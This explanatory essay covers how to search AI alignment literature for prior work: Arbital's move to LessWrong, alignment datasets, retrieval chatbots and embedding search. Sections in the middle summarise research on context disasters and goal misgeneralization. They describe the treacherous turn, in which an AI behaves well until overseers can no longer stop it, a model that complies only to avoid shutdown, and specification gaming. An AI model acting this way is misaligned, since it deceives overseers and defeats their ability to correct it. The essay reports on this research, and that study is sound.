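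The EA Forum didn't consistently require tags to have a minimum number of posts. In *Reworking the tagging system*, a user counted 46 tags with no posts, almost a quarter of the total, and proposed that anyone creating a tag be required to apply it to at least one post. A searcher who finds an empty tag can infer that somebody thought the topic important enough to name, but might wrongly conclude that nobody has written about it when relevant posts exist and just haven't been tagged.

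*Please tag your posts* describes tags as immensely useful for learning about a topic, but says that relevant posts often lacked them, which led to hours of guessing search terms. Tagging a post would take its author less than a minute. If a missing tag costs a searcher two hours, adding it saves time on average as long as there is more than a 1 in 120 chance that it spares someone that search. The difficulty is that the time saved is a stranger's, perhaps years later.

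## Arbital: alignment articles that became hard to reach and were later restored

Many of LessWrong's best wiki pages came from Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI alignment and mathematics. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote about a quarter of a million words there, mostly on alignment. Arbital's developer gave up on it in 2017, and the site slowly stopped working. In February 2025 the LessWrong team moved its public pages to LessWrong, where they are easy to read again. But researchers have since renamed some of the ideas, so a search using today's terms can still miss the pages.

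### A successor to Wikipedia that lacked writers

Yudkowsky proposed Arbital to the programmer Alexei Andreev in 2014. Andreev turned it down after finding that almost every similar project had failed, but changed his mind in January 2015. His *Arbital postmortem* (2018) gives the history. He and Yudkowsky hoped to build a better Wikipedia. Each page would explain one concept, and the site would choose a sequence of pages to suit what each reader already knew. They planned to add debates, ratings and karma later.

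They worried that a site about AI safety, written mostly by Yudkowsky, would not be widely accepted, so in 2016 they concentrated on mathematics. Many people wanted to read intuitive explanations, but hardly anyone would write them. At its peak, Arbital had about a dozen regular writers and 50 to 200 readers a day. One person who had declined to write for it explained in a comment on the postmortem that an Arbital page earned little credit and depended on other people's pages being clear, while answering a question on a mathematics forum earned quick thanks from someone with a particular confusion.

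In December 2016, alexei and Eric B offered Arbital as a home for discussions that had scattered as LessWrong declined (*Arbital as single conversational locus*). A year later, Andreev was closing the company and handing its software to MIRI, and Arbital had become another site to search for prior work.

By the time of the move, nobody could register or log in, and pages loaded slowly or not at all, according to the team's announcement, *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*. Search had also broken at one point, and Oliver Habryka said that restrictions at the site's hosting service made it very hard to fix, in an exchange reproduced in *Proposal* on gwern.net. GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, had copied Arbital years earlier, so people who knew about the copy could still read the articles. The copy loaded quickly but lacked many features.

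### The imported features

Arbital let writers create several versions of a page, called lenses, which LessWrong shows as tabs. One lens might suit programmers and another beginners. A critic might also write a rival account instead of rewriting somebody else's. Readers can "like" each lens, and the most popular comes first. Someone checking whether an idea is new should open every tab, because the idea may appear in only one.

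Before the import, Gwern, who runs gwern.net, warned that wikis with parallel versions tend to fail because they usually have too few editors to keep even one version of each page current. Gwern gave Arbital as an example. LessWrong has a larger community than Arbital had, but the objection still applies to specialised pages that few people can improve.

When a reader holds the cursor over a link, LessWrong shows a summary of the linked page. By default this is the page's first paragraph, but writers can now supply one or more summaries of their own. A good summary lets a searcher rule out an irrelevant page without opening it. Writers can also include newer terms in a summary for people who don't recognise the title.

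LessWrong also imported "redlinks", links to pages that don't exist yet, which Arbital writers used to mark concepts that still needed an explanation. A searcher who finds a redlink matching their idea learns that somebody had already named something similar, and can check the surrounding text for clues to what it meant. The idea may still be new, since whoever named it may not have worked it out.

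Likes also determine the order of LessWrong's list of concepts. Each page takes the score of its best-liked lens, so a page whose main text scores 30 and whose second lens scores 50 ranks above a page that scores 40. A commenter pointed out that the tag "Rationality Quotes" had 136 posts but appeared far down the list because it had no likes, and suggested ranking pages by (k + 10) × (t + 10), where k is the score from likes and t is the number of tagged posts. That would give "Rationality Quotes" 1,460 points, compared with 500 for a page with a score of 40 and no posts. Someone replied that having many tagged posts shouldn't by itself earn a page a high rank, and that much of the current score came from two people who had gone through the list. The top of the list is therefore a good guide to what those two thought worth reading, but someone looking for an obscure idea needs to go much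 further down.

### What Arbital meant by a context disaster

The announcement recommends 19 of Yudkowsky's pages. The third is "Context disaster", with a note that the current term for this would be "misgeneralization". The note is a useful lead for searchers, but the two terms cover different sets of cases.

Yudkowsky's *Context disaster* starts from a common proposal for making AI safe, which is to watch an AI's behaviour while it is weak and only then let it become powerful. A context disaster occurs when good behaviour in the weak AI fails to lead to good outcomes once the AI is smarter or free to act. Yudkowsky compares this to drawing balls from one barrel to predict the contents of another, since the draws give a statistical guarantee only about the first barrel.

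One class of context disaster occurs because a smarter AI has more options. Let V measure what people truly value, with V = 0 if they never run the AI. Let π(t) be the plan that the AI, choosing among its options at time t, expects to serve its own goal best. In simplified notation, the disaster is that

E[V | π(t)] > 0, but E[V | π(u)] < 0 at some later time u.

For example, suppose an AI's goal is to produce smiles. While it is weak, its best plan is to do useful work that makes people happy. Once it can build molecular machines, the same rule for choosing plans leads it to fill the galaxies with tiny smiley faces.

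Another class is the treacherous turn, a form of deceptive alignment in which the AI behaves well until its programmers can no longer stop it. In the remaining cases, something else goes wrong when the AI thinks harder. For example, it might model people in such detail that the models become sapient.

John Danaher, an academic critic of such scenarios, objected that rigorous tests in a confined environment should show whether an AI is friendly. He thought no amount of evidence could reassure people who worried about treacherous turns. Yudkowsky replied with the example of a con artist who hopes to steal ten billion dollars on Wednesday. Asking a stranger for five-dollar bills on Tuesday wouldn't reveal whether he is a con artist, because a con artist would hand them over as readily as an honest person. If one stranger in ten is a con artist, the chance is still one in ten after a hundred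 bills. Yudkowsky accepted that other evidence could help, such as a record of the AI's thoughts that would capture its first intention to hide them.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues later studied a related failure experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Their agents learned by trial and error to earn a reward. Goal misgeneralization occurs when such an agent still acts capably in a new environment but earns little reward, apparently because it is pursuing a different goal. An agent that gets stuck or behaves randomly has a capability failure instead.

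Their main experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, and the agent earned a reward only for reaching it. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agent usually ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level. To test whether the agent was trying to reach the end wall, they made the wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right every time.

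Such an agent still picks up some coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up, found that a standard agent got the coin in 59% of test levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The small difference could come from learning to avoid monsters and lava. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the original experiment and found that the agent earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible, which is strong evidence that it wasn't looking for the coin.

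In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made agents pursue it much more reliably. But this fix only works if the designers know which feature to vary. Shah and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an AI scheduler trained before the COVID-19 pandemic, which learns to book restaurants when its user wants to meet friends in whatever way suits her. Nobody would have thought to include a pandemic in its training. Yudkowsky's problem is even harder, because a weak AI may have no way to try the options that a stronger one will favor.

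### How far the two ideas match

In both cases, an AI behaves well in one setting and then competently does the wrong thing in another. Shah and colleagues also discuss a model that behaves well only because it expects its overseers to shut it down otherwise, which is very close to a treacherous turn.

In goal misgeneralization, the designers reward the right thing but the AI still learns the wrong goal. The later literature calls rewarding the wrong thing goal misspecification or specification gaming. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) draws this distinction and uses CoinRun to explain it. A context disaster, by contrast, can happen whether the designers reward the right thing or the wrong thing. Yudkowsky says that the smile-making goal may be "known or unknown to the programmers", so they may have written it themselves.

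They also differ in what changes. For Yudkowsky, the main change is that the AI becomes more capable, whereas in CoinRun the agent stays the same and the coin moves. In the closest experiment to Yudkowsky's idea, by Shah and colleagues, an agent gets reward for chopping down trees, which grow back faster the more of them remain. While the agent is clumsy, chopping faster always brings more reward. Its growing skill then leads it to clear nearly all the trees, and it gets almost no reward for a long time, until it learns to leave some standing.

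The table applies both terms to particular cases, using the broader definition by Shah and colleagues for goal misgeneralization.

| Case | Context disaster? | Goal misgeneralization? |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers tell an AI to produce smiles, and it later finds a harmful way | Yes | No, the goal was wrong from the start |
| An AI rewarded correctly for helping people learns to produce smiles, and later finds a harmful way | Yes | Yes |
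| The CoinRun agent runs past the coin | Doubtful, it is no more capable than before | Yes |
| The tree-chopping agent clears the trees | Yes, on a small scale | Yes |
| A smarter AI's models of people become sapient | Yes | No, its goal need not have changed |

The later work therefore goes beyond rediscovery, giving definitions that researchers can apply to a trained agent, the first demonstrations, and a partial remedy. Someone who took the announcement's note literally might wrongly dismiss the CoinRun result as something Arbital had already covered, or wrongly assume that research on goal misgeneralization covers everything on Yudkowsky's page.

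Langosco and colleagues cite a different Arbital page, "Optimization daemons", which Yudkowsky wrote in 2016, as an early public discussion of related concerns. They claim only that no previous academic work had focused on goal misgeneralization, and they credit forum posts for the ideas behind two of their other experiments. Shah and colleagues cite no Arbital page. Neither paper mentions context disasters, so their references don't lead directly to Yudkowsky's page on the subject. The omission is understandable because the ideas differ so much, but the page would have been worth citing for its argument that growing capability can itself be the change of context.

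### One name replaced and another kept

An optimization daemon is, roughly, a part of an AI system that starts pursuing its own goals because training or some other search process happened to favour it. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) used "mesa-optimizer" to mean a trained model that searches for ways to meet its own objective. In a footnote, they said they hoped to replace the older "optimization daemon" framework, which they considered potentially misleading, partly because the term came from discussions of humans and evolution. Readers can therefore trace the idea back using its old name.

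Hubinger and colleagues also described a failure like the one in CoinRun before anyone had demonstrated it. In their example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a new maze with blue doors, it might head for other red objects instead. They noted that an agent's capabilities might generalise while its objective did not. Hubinger called this an "objective robustness failure" in 2020. Langosco and colleagues used that term in an earlier version of their paper, then switched to "goal misgeneralization", which Rohin Shah had proposed, to avoid having two terms for one phenomenon. A thorough search for work from 2016 to 2022 has to include all of these names.

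Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes how an AI may respond when programmers penalise a particular bad behaviour that it ranks highest. It may switch to the most similar behaviour that avoids the penalty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI meant to make people happy gives heroin a score of 100, a similar drug 99 and useful work 20. If the programmers ban heroin, the AI will choose the similar drug over useful work.

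The forum post *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* uses Arbital's name for the problem, so anyone who knows the term can find both the post and the Arbital article. A newcomer might search for "loopholes" or "specification gaming" instead. Searching for "specification gaming" would lead to relevant research on badly specified goals, but not necessarily to Arbital's narrower point that fixing one bad behaviour can produce the one most similar to it.

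### After the move

Since the import, Arbital's pages load properly, LessWrong's search covers them, and links connect them to the rest of the site's wiki. The team also planned to redirect old Arbital links to the new pages, which would help readers of papers that cite the old links, such as the one by Langosco and colleagues. Imported pages can keep their original authors and dates. For example, the proposal to reunite scattered discussions still carries its authors' names and the date 20 December 2016, so a searcher can see that it is older than the import.

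In November 2026 the "Context disaster" page still had its old title and mentioned neither misgeneralization nor the experiments. One of its footnotes still contains a request for readers to suggest better terminology. The note connecting the page to the current term is in the announcement, so someone who searches for "misgeneralization" may have to find the announcement before they find the page.

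Such pages are hard to update partly because many are written in one person's voice. The LessWrong team said it would set a substantially higher bar for edits to high-quality pages of this kind. This protects Yudkowsky's arguments from careless changes, but makes it less likely that somebody will add a later result. A reader who wanted to dispute one of the articles found that clicking the comment button hid the text and showed a prompt for changes to the wikitag. The team agreed to reconsider the prompt's wording, but preferred to keep comments less prominent on wiki pages because many comments would go out of date.

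Lenses and summaries could help with this. A contributor could leave Yudkowsky's text unchanged and add a lens to "Context disaster" that gives the newer terms, links to the CoinRun and tree-chopping experiments, and explains which cases the experiments don't cover. That would take perhaps an hour, but Arbital's founders discovered that many more people want to read such explanations than to write them.

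## The Alignment Research Dataset and the chatbots built on it

Importing Arbital made one site's pages searchable on LessWrong. Other people have tried to gather the whole alignment literature, from papers to transcripts of talks, into one collection that a program can search. One such collection, the Alignment Research Dataset of 2022, became the basis for several chatbots. These chatbots can help a newcomer learn what researchers have said about a topic, but they are much less reliable for checking whether an idea is new.

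### A bibliography made by hand

In December 2020, Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel published the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*. TAI, or transformative AI, is roughly AI that would change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Riedel and Deibel wanted to help donors judge research organisations by their output, and to give later projects a starting point.

The database listed about 930 works. Riedel and Deibel aimed for near-complete coverage only of the papers, books and reports that 17 organisations with an interest in safety had produced since 2016, which made up about 360 of the works. They included a work only if it was motivated by the safety of transformative AI, and left it out if its authors would probably have written it anyway. This rule makes sense for donors, but it excludes a lot of prior work. For example, academics studied entanglement for other reasons, so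 someone with an idea about superposition would have found little of that research in the database.

Riedel and Deibel held web posts to a stricter standard than papers. Anything good enough for arXiv passed their quality test, but a blog post had to be notable in the community, which they admitted was a subjective judgement. They couldn't document every post about safety, but they didn't want to lose influential ones that hadn't been formally published. The database had 358 web items, including 161 from the Alignment Forum, LessWrong and the EA Forum, and they described their selection as pretty random. Obscure posts, which searchers most need help finding, were the least likely to be included.

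The database's dates can also be years late, because Riedel and Deibel used an article's publication date even when a preprint had appeared earlier. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper on decision theory, was available by 2017 but is dated 2020. Anyone using the database to settle who had an idea first would have to look up the preprints.

### What went into the 2022 dataset

Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) went much further in *Understanding AI alignment research*, collecting almost every kind of public text on the subject. They did this at AI Safety Camp, a programme where people new to the field do research in teams.

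| Source | Texts |
|---|---|
| LessWrong posts | 28,252 |
| arXiv papers that a classifier picked out | 4,621 |
| Alignment Forum posts | 2,138 |
| Blogs and personal websites | 1,326 |
| arXiv papers on alignment that the team chose by hand | 707 |
| Wiki pages | 582 |
| Transcripts of talks and interviews | 494 |
| Newsletter summaries | 420 |
| Reports and papers from outside arXiv | 372 |
| Books | 23 |

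The dataset also included 1,679 other AI papers and 1,000 papers on quantum physics for comparison. Speech-to-text software transcribed many of the talks and paid contractors corrected the transcripts, which made it possible to search for ideas that someone had only mentioned aloud. The wiki pages included 223 from Arbital, so anyone who downloaded the dataset could read them even when Arbital wouldn't load.

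### Five clusters of research

Kirchner and colleagues then looked for subfields among the Alignment Forum posts and arXiv papers. They used a model called SPECTER to turn each text into an embedding of 768 numbers. SPECTER needs a title and an abstract, so for forum posts they used the first two to five paragraphs as the abstract.

Kirchner and colleagues sorted the embeddings into five groups using k-means. The program starts with five points, assigns each text to the nearest one, moves each point to the average position of its texts, and repeats until the groups stop changing. They chose five groups after checking how much each extra group improved the fit, and acknowledged that the choice was partly subjective. They then named the groups by skimming the texts in each and seeing who had written the most of them.

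| Cluster | Texts | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | 988 | Concepts and formal theory |
| Value alignment | 670 | Learning what people want and building AI that respects it |
| Tool alignment | 593 | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models |
| Agent alignment | 567 | Systems that act in an environment, usually trained by reward |
| AI governance | 383 | Politics, economics and ethics of the transition to advanced AI |

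The sizes are approximate at best, because they add up to 3,201 and the two sources contain only 2,845 texts.

Work in the three more theoretical clusters (foundations, values and governance) tended to appear on the Alignment Forum, and applied work on arXiv. Someone who searches only arXiv for a theoretical idea will therefore miss most of the places it might have appeared. A few authors dominated the foundations cluster, so asking them about an idea could cover a lot of that literature. Stuart Armstrong, who proposed utility indifference, wrote 154 of its texts.

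Others have found the clusters useful as an overview of the field. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) lists representative papers for most of them. But the clusters are much too coarse for a novelty check. Kirchner and colleagues point out that two texts in the same cluster may have different methods and aims. A post's embedding also depends only on its title and opening, so an idea that first appears later in the post has no effect on it.

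### A fall in papers that wasn't real

In Kirchner and colleagues' yearly counts, the number of alignment papers on arXiv dropped sharply after 2019, while posts on the Alignment Forum kept increasing. They suspected that the drop came from how they had collected the papers, rather than from researchers abandoning papers for posts. For arXiv, they had started from the 2020 bibliography and added later papers by hand, and they had been conservative about what they added.

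Riedel and Deibel had encountered a similar puzzle. The safety organisations in their study produced 73 technical papers in 2019 but only 50 in 2020. The number of governance and strategy papers didn't fall, and the number of technical works rose from 125 to 161 when web posts were included. They considered the pandemic and a shift towards blogging as possible explanations. They also noted that organisations take time to list new papers, and that a review article can't mention later papers. They couldn't explain the drop and warned readers not to draw strong conclusions from it.

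To look for missing papers, Kirchner and colleagues trained a classifier that scores each paper from 0 to 100% on how closely its embedding resembles those of alignment papers. They trained it on the 707 papers they had chosen and the papers those 707 cited. On papers not used in training, its AUC was 0.75, which means that if one paper were picked at random from each group, the alignment paper would score higher 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The classifier also reliably rejected papers on quantum physics.

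They ran the classifier on every paper in arXiv's artificial intelligence section and kept those that scored above 75%. This added 4,621 papers, more than six times as many as they had found by hand. With these included, the number of papers rose about as fast as the number of forum posts, and the fall disappeared.

The new count also has errors. If the team had missed an alignment paper that one of their 707 papers cited, it became a training example of what the classifier should reject. The classifier also accepts some irrelevant papers, and their number grows with arXiv. As a made-up example, if it wrongly accepts 5% of irrelevant papers and the section grows from 2,000 irrelevant papers a year to 10,000, the number wrongly accepted would rise from 100 to 500, which would look like growth in alignment research. So the classifier gives good reason to think the fall was a collection error,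 but a less exact estimate of how fast the field was growing.

A researcher can easily make the same mistake on a smaller scale. They might find a dozen texts on a topic up to 2019 and none after, and decide that everyone has neglected it since. They should first check whether the collection has many texts on any topic from later years.

### How current and complete the dataset is

Volunteers from Stampy, a project that answers questions about AI safety on AISafety.info, soon took over the dataset. One of them wrote in *AI Alignment Literature* (2022) that several software engineers from the project were starting to work on AI safety full-time, and that the group would make the dataset searchable for alignment researchers.

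Their version, the *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, has 14,271 entries, about a third of the number in the 2022 paper. The volunteers preferred quality to quantity, so they kept only selected posts from LessWrong and the EA Forum. They also added some important sources, including the Transformer Circuits site, where *Toy Models of Superposition* appeared. Each entry can record how many comments a post received, but not the comments themselves. Someone using the dataset to study utility indifference would therefore miss the lottery objection to Armstrong's report, which a reader made in a comment.

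In 2025, Hugging Face, which hosts the public copy of StampyAI's *alignment-research-dataset*, listed the last update as 16 November 2023. The files of blog posts and YouTube transcripts are about three months older than most of the others. In a 2026 comment on the LessWrong post *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a developer working on the code confirmed that the public copy was out of date and said they were the main bottleneck to updating it. The public copy therefore can't include Wentworth and Lorell's 2024 shutdown proposal, or anything else published after that update.

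The volunteers may have their own newer copy of the dataset. They had set up a process to fetch new articles regularly, and the Alignment Research Feed, a website that recommends research, listed items up to 20 April 2026, including answers from AISafety.info. But it isn't clear that the feed uses the dataset, and a user of the volunteers' chatbot reported that it seemed to be missing some relevant sites. It is safer for an outsider to assume that the collection stops in November 2023 unless they find a later item in it.

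Newer collections have different gaps. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database of close to 4,000 papers. Claude was first asked to find as many AI safety papers as it could, and it found about 350. The search then expanded to some 8,000 papers that cited at least three of those, and Claude read the roughly 3,000 that it was confident were about safety. Readers soon noticed that two papers from Transformer Circuits were missing because their arXiv versions had almost no citations. They also noticed that the database had nothing from the online journal Distill, which published *Zoom In*, an article on polysemantic neurons. The older dataset covers Distill, so it is worth searching both.

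*The Guardrail*, another recent tool, uses a language model to find safety research among each day's new arXiv papers, much as the 2022 classifier did. Its developer says the model catches most things but isn't perfect. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* covers blog posts as well as papers, but not private documents, tweets or Discord chats. Arb Research says the review mostly captures work that is already clear enough to write a paper about. None of these collections is likely to include a half-formed idea from a chat group.

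### From a question to an answer with citations

In spring 2023 Henri Lemoine, Thomas Lemoine and Fraser Lee, three students at McGill University, built a chatbot called AlignmentSearch on the dataset. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search fetches relevant passages and a language model then writes an answer from them. Researchers had described the technique in 2020, and the students said only its application to alignment was new.

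1. The program cuts every document into passages of about 220 tokens (words or pieces of words) and attaches the title and author to each passage.
2. A model from OpenAI computes an embedding for each passage. For the whole dataset, this cost about $50.
3. When somebody asks a question, the same model computes the question's embedding, and the program finds the passages whose embeddings are closest to it.
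4. The program sends those passages to ChatGPT with the question and instructions on how to cite them.
5. ChatGPT writes an answer with links to the sources.

A small example with invented numbers shows how the third step works. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the embeddings in this example have two, and each has length 1. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is then the product of their first numbers plus the product of their second numbers. A user asks whether anyone has proposed splitting an AI into two subagents that can veto each other's actions, and the question's embedding is (0.6, 0.8).

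| Passage | Embedding | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| A: proposes two subagents with vetoes | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 |
| B: explains the shutdown problem | (1, 0) | 0.6 + 0 = 0.60 |
| C: discusses export controls on computer chips | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.48 − 0.48 = 0 |

If the program fetches two passages, it picks A and B, and ChatGPT can answer that somebody has proposed the idea and link to the source. The user's words don't have to match the author's, as they do in a keyword search.

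Cutting documents into passages can separate a statement from the context needed to understand it. A post of 4,000 tokens becomes about 18 passages, and one of them might contain only "it should receive the difference", with no indication that "it" is an AI facing shutdown. The title and author help a little. They also let the program answer questions about what a particular researcher thinks, even when the passage doesn't name the researcher.

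The students removed LessWrong posts with negative karma so that the chatbot wouldn't repeat foolish claims. This makes sense for teaching beginners, but it removes material that is useful for a novelty check. An unpopular post may be the first statement of an idea, and the comments explaining what is wrong with it may be the best answer to the next person who proposes it.

The AISafety.info team's AI Safety Chatbot follows the same steps and adds several features for beginners. It offers three levels of difficulty, which use the same passages but give the language model different instructions. Readers can see short human-written definitions of technical terms. Each answer ends with suggested questions that volunteers have already answered, and those human answers appear on a darker background. The team called the chatbot a very early prototype and warned that it might be inaccurate despite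 its citations.

### The $5,000 bounty

The students built AlignmentSearch in response to a bounty. In early 2023, a LessWrong user called ArthurB noticed that many people who had just heard about the dangers of AI were raising the same weak objections. In *Speed running everyone through the bad alignment bingo*, ArthurB offered $5,000 for the best chatbot, submitted by the end of March, that could take such people through the standard replies. The chatbot had to search for relevant material and write answers that reflected that material's content and opinions, "with infinite patience".

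Such a chatbot could save people from writing many of the same dismissals again, since it can repeat an old answer and link to it as often as necessary. It could also dismiss objections by mistake. If someone raises an objection that only sounds like a common one, the closest passages will answer the common one, and a model instructed to reflect the opinions in those passages will probably do the same. ArthurB expected the typical error to be an irrelevant or off-the-mark answer, and compared the method to filling in the gaps between FAQ entries. One commenter thought a carefully written FAQ would still be more valuable than a fairly good chatbot.

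ArthurB gave laserfiche the prize for the best entry and said it was also the only entry. But other people had linked to several chatbots in the comments, including AlignmentSearch and an early version of the AISafety.info chatbot. ArthurB didn't describe any test or scores.

Other teams also did little testing. *AI Safety + Alignment Q&A Chatbot*, a set of slides dated 13 April 2023, lists five working demonstrations and puts "Testing" last among the remaining tasks. The McGill students said that AlignmentSearch's answers were far better than those of ChatGPT alone and at least as good as those of GPT-4 and Bing, but this was their impression from reading them. One user who tried it for a few minutes found that it struggled with basic questions, such as why people think AI is an existential risk. The students agreed that this sometimes happened, and said they saw fewer such errors with the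 full dataset. Both teams planned to let users rate answers with a thumbs up or down.

Ratings like these would show whether people like the answers, but a user can't rate a chatbot down for missing a source they have never heard of. A better test for novelty checks would be to restate 100 old ideas in new words and count how often the chatbot cites the original.

### Why "has nobody proposed this?" is the harder question

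As an invented example, suppose 20 public documents discuss how to make an AI accept shutdown, and a dataset contains 12 of them. A chatbot can give a good answer to "What is known about making an AI accept shutdown?" from any four or five of the 12, since they will repeat many of the same points. The eight documents outside the dataset would add detail, but most users wouldn't notice their absence.

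Suppose that only one of the 20 documents proposes two subagents with vetoes, and that it is equally likely to be any of them. The chatbot needs that document to answer "Has nobody proposed this?" correctly. There is a 40% chance that it is one of the eight missing documents, in which case better embeddings or a better language model won't help.

The user also can't tell when a relevant passage is missing from the dataset. In the earlier example, if passage A isn't in the dataset, the program fetches B and C, with the same similarities as if nobody had ever written A. The program always returns the closest passages it has, and ChatGPT can usually write something fluent about them. Even a careful answer, such as "these sources don't mention the idea", covers only the few passages that ChatGPT received.

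A low top score isn't good evidence of novelty either. Here the best remaining similarity is 0.60, which could mean that the idea is new, that the dataset lacks the source, or that the source is there but describes the idea very differently. AlignmentSearch had a mode that showed the retrieved passages without a written answer, which is better for novelty checks because the user can judge each passage.

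Searchers can get some idea of a collection's gaps by looking for documents they know exist. A user of a search app built on Riedel and Deibel's database looked for "AI and compute", a well-known OpenAI post, and didn't find it. A search for "open ai" returned mostly work by others. Changing the spelling brought up OpenAI's work but not the post, so the user concluded that the database didn't include it. Somebody who looks for ten relevant documents and finds six could estimate that the collection covers about 60% of the topic. The true figure is probably lower, because the documents people already know tend to be famous, and collectors are more likely to have included those.

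Programs that search the live web avoid some of these gaps. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), four AI agents called librarians survey earlier work before other agents propose methods for fixing a particular alignment failure. One covers general safety training, another covers methods for that specific failure, a third covers its causes and measurement, and the fourth covers recent work in neighbouring areas. They write a short guide to reproducing each method they find. The other agents can search the web and add entries throughout the project, so the survey has no fixed cut-off date. But the librarians search for known methods to build on, not to check whether a proposal is new. Even if they find nothing like it, the same idea may already be in a comment or an old post that their web searches didn't reach.

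## Meaning-based search engines for LessWrong

The public copy of the Alignment Research Dataset leaves out comments and most LessWrong posts, and it stops in 2023. In 2026 two LessWrong readers built search engines that cover far more of the site. Both engines compare embeddings, as AlignmentSearch did, but return a ranked list of documents instead of a written answer.

### Situate and Rumble

This section calls the engines Situate and Rumble, after their web addresses. Situate's author wanted a LessWrong equivalent of Connected Papers, a tool that finds academic papers related to a given one. The author also thought newcomers to AI safety needed help relating new posts to past discussion, because much of the most advanced discussion happens among a small group of long-standing members. *I built a semantic search engine for LessWrong* lists what the engine covers.

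| Source | Documents |
|---|---|
| LessWrong posts | 36,220 |
| Short posts on LessWrong users' personal pages | 6,329 |
| LessWrong comments | 289,721 |
| Substack posts from 173 publications | 40,289 |

The LessWrong documents all have at least 5 karma. More than three-quarters of the total are comments.

A user enters the address of a LessWrong or Substack post, and Situate lists the 100 most similar documents. Someone with an unpublished draft has to enter the address of a published post that resembles it instead. Situate's author has a private version that accepts any text, but thought it would be too expensive and complicated to offer to everyone.

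Rumble accepts any text. Its author ran an embedding model over every LessWrong post so that people could paste in a draft and see the most similar posts. When the author pasted in the text of Rumble's announcement, *Semantic search over every LessWrong post*, the top match was Situate's announcement.

Situate's author replied that it was cool that they had had a similar idea, and called Rumble's search by custom text a clear improvement. In response to the worry about expense, Rumble's author said that each search costs $0.00000026, or about 26 cents per million. The overlap did little harm, since Rumble added a feature that Situate lacked and readers could compare the two through the link between their announcements.

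This was an easy test for Rumble, though. Both announcements are short, deal with a single subject and use the words "semantic search" and "LessWrong", so a keyword search would probably have found the match too. Neither announcement mentions an older engine for effective altruism and rationality writing, which Bergman had offered in a short informal note in *Aaron Bergman's Shortform*. Rumble covers only posts, so it could not find that note.

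Situate's announcement appeared on or after 19 April 2026, when its database was last updated. The announcement gives only the day and month of that update, but it names an embedding model, Voyage-3.5, that came out in May 2025. Rumble's announcement links to Situate's, so it came later.

### How averaging hides a passage

Situate splits each long document into passages of about 360 tokens, using headings where it can, and keeps short documents whole. Voyage-3.5 turns each passage into an embedding of 1,024 numbers. Situate averages each document's passage embeddings into one and ranks documents by cosine similarity to the document the user entered.

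Averaging works well when a post is about one thing, but badly when the idea takes up one paragraph of a long post about something else, which is common in old prior work.

Suppose a post has ten passages. One matches the query exactly, and the other nine are unrelated to it and to each other. If every embedding has length 1 and unrelated embeddings are at right angles, the average reaches 0.1 in each of ten directions. Its length is √(10 × 0.1²), or about 0.316. Its cosine similarity to the query is therefore

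0.1 / 0.316 ≈ 0.32.

If the nine other passages all share one topic, the similarity is lower. The average has a component of 0.1 along the query and 0.9 along the other topic, so its length is √(0.1² + 0.9²) ≈ 0.906, and its similarity to the query is 0.1 / 0.906 ≈ 0.11.

The table compares these two posts with a third invented post, which is only loosely related to the query but stays on one subject.

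| Post with ten passages | Similarity of the average | Similarity of the best passage |
|---|---|---|
| One exact match, nine passages on nine other topics | 0.32 | 1 |
| One exact match, nine passages on one other topic | 0.11 | 1 |
| Ten passages on one loosely related topic | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A search by averages ranks the third post highest, although it doesn't contain the idea. Situate shows only 100 results from about 372,000 documents. If one document in a thousand scored above 0.32, roughly 370 would rank ahead of the first post, so the user would never see it.

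Most comments avoid this problem because they are short enough to have their own embedding. An objection in a two-paragraph comment may therefore be easier to find in Situate than the same objection in the middle of a 4,000-token post, which has about eleven passages.

Real similarity scores are also closer together than these. In *Finding related posts with embeddings*, Buytaert (2026) describes adding a list of related posts to a personal blog and finding that ordinary cosine similarity made almost every post look related. If unrelated passages have a similarity of 0.5 to each other and to the query, instead of 0, a ten-passage post with one exact match scores 0.74 when its passage embeddings are averaged, and an unrelated post scores 0.67. A user might take 0.67 for a fairly close match.

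To correct for this, Buytaert subtracted the average embedding of all the posts from each post's embedding, which removes what the posts have in common. In this example, that would bring the two scores back to 0.32 and 0. This makes the contrast clearer, but the exact match still counts for only a tenth of its post.

### Searching by passage and reranking

The direct remedy is to keep the embedding of every passage and rank each post by its best-matching passage. Both posts with an exact match then score 1, as the last column of the table shows. This requires storing and comparing many more embeddings. A passage taken out of context can also match by accident, and a long post has more chances of this than a short one.

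Embedding a whole post without splitting it removes the averaging step but doesn't fully solve the problem, because one list of numbers still has to represent everything in the post. The same applies to the query. If an author pastes in an entire draft with a long introduction, the engine will look for posts on the same general subject. Pasting in only the paragraph that states the idea should find closer matches, and it is easy to try both.

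Reranking is a second stage that orders the results more accurately. An embedding model processes each text separately, usually before anyone searches. A reranker processes the query and one result together and scores how well they match. For instance, it might give a low score to a post about vetoes at the United Nations when the query is about vetoes between two parts of an AI. Scoring 372,000 documents this way for every query would be far too slow, so the reranker scores only the best results from the first stage. It can't recover a post that averaging has pushed out of the top 100, so it works best after a search by passage.

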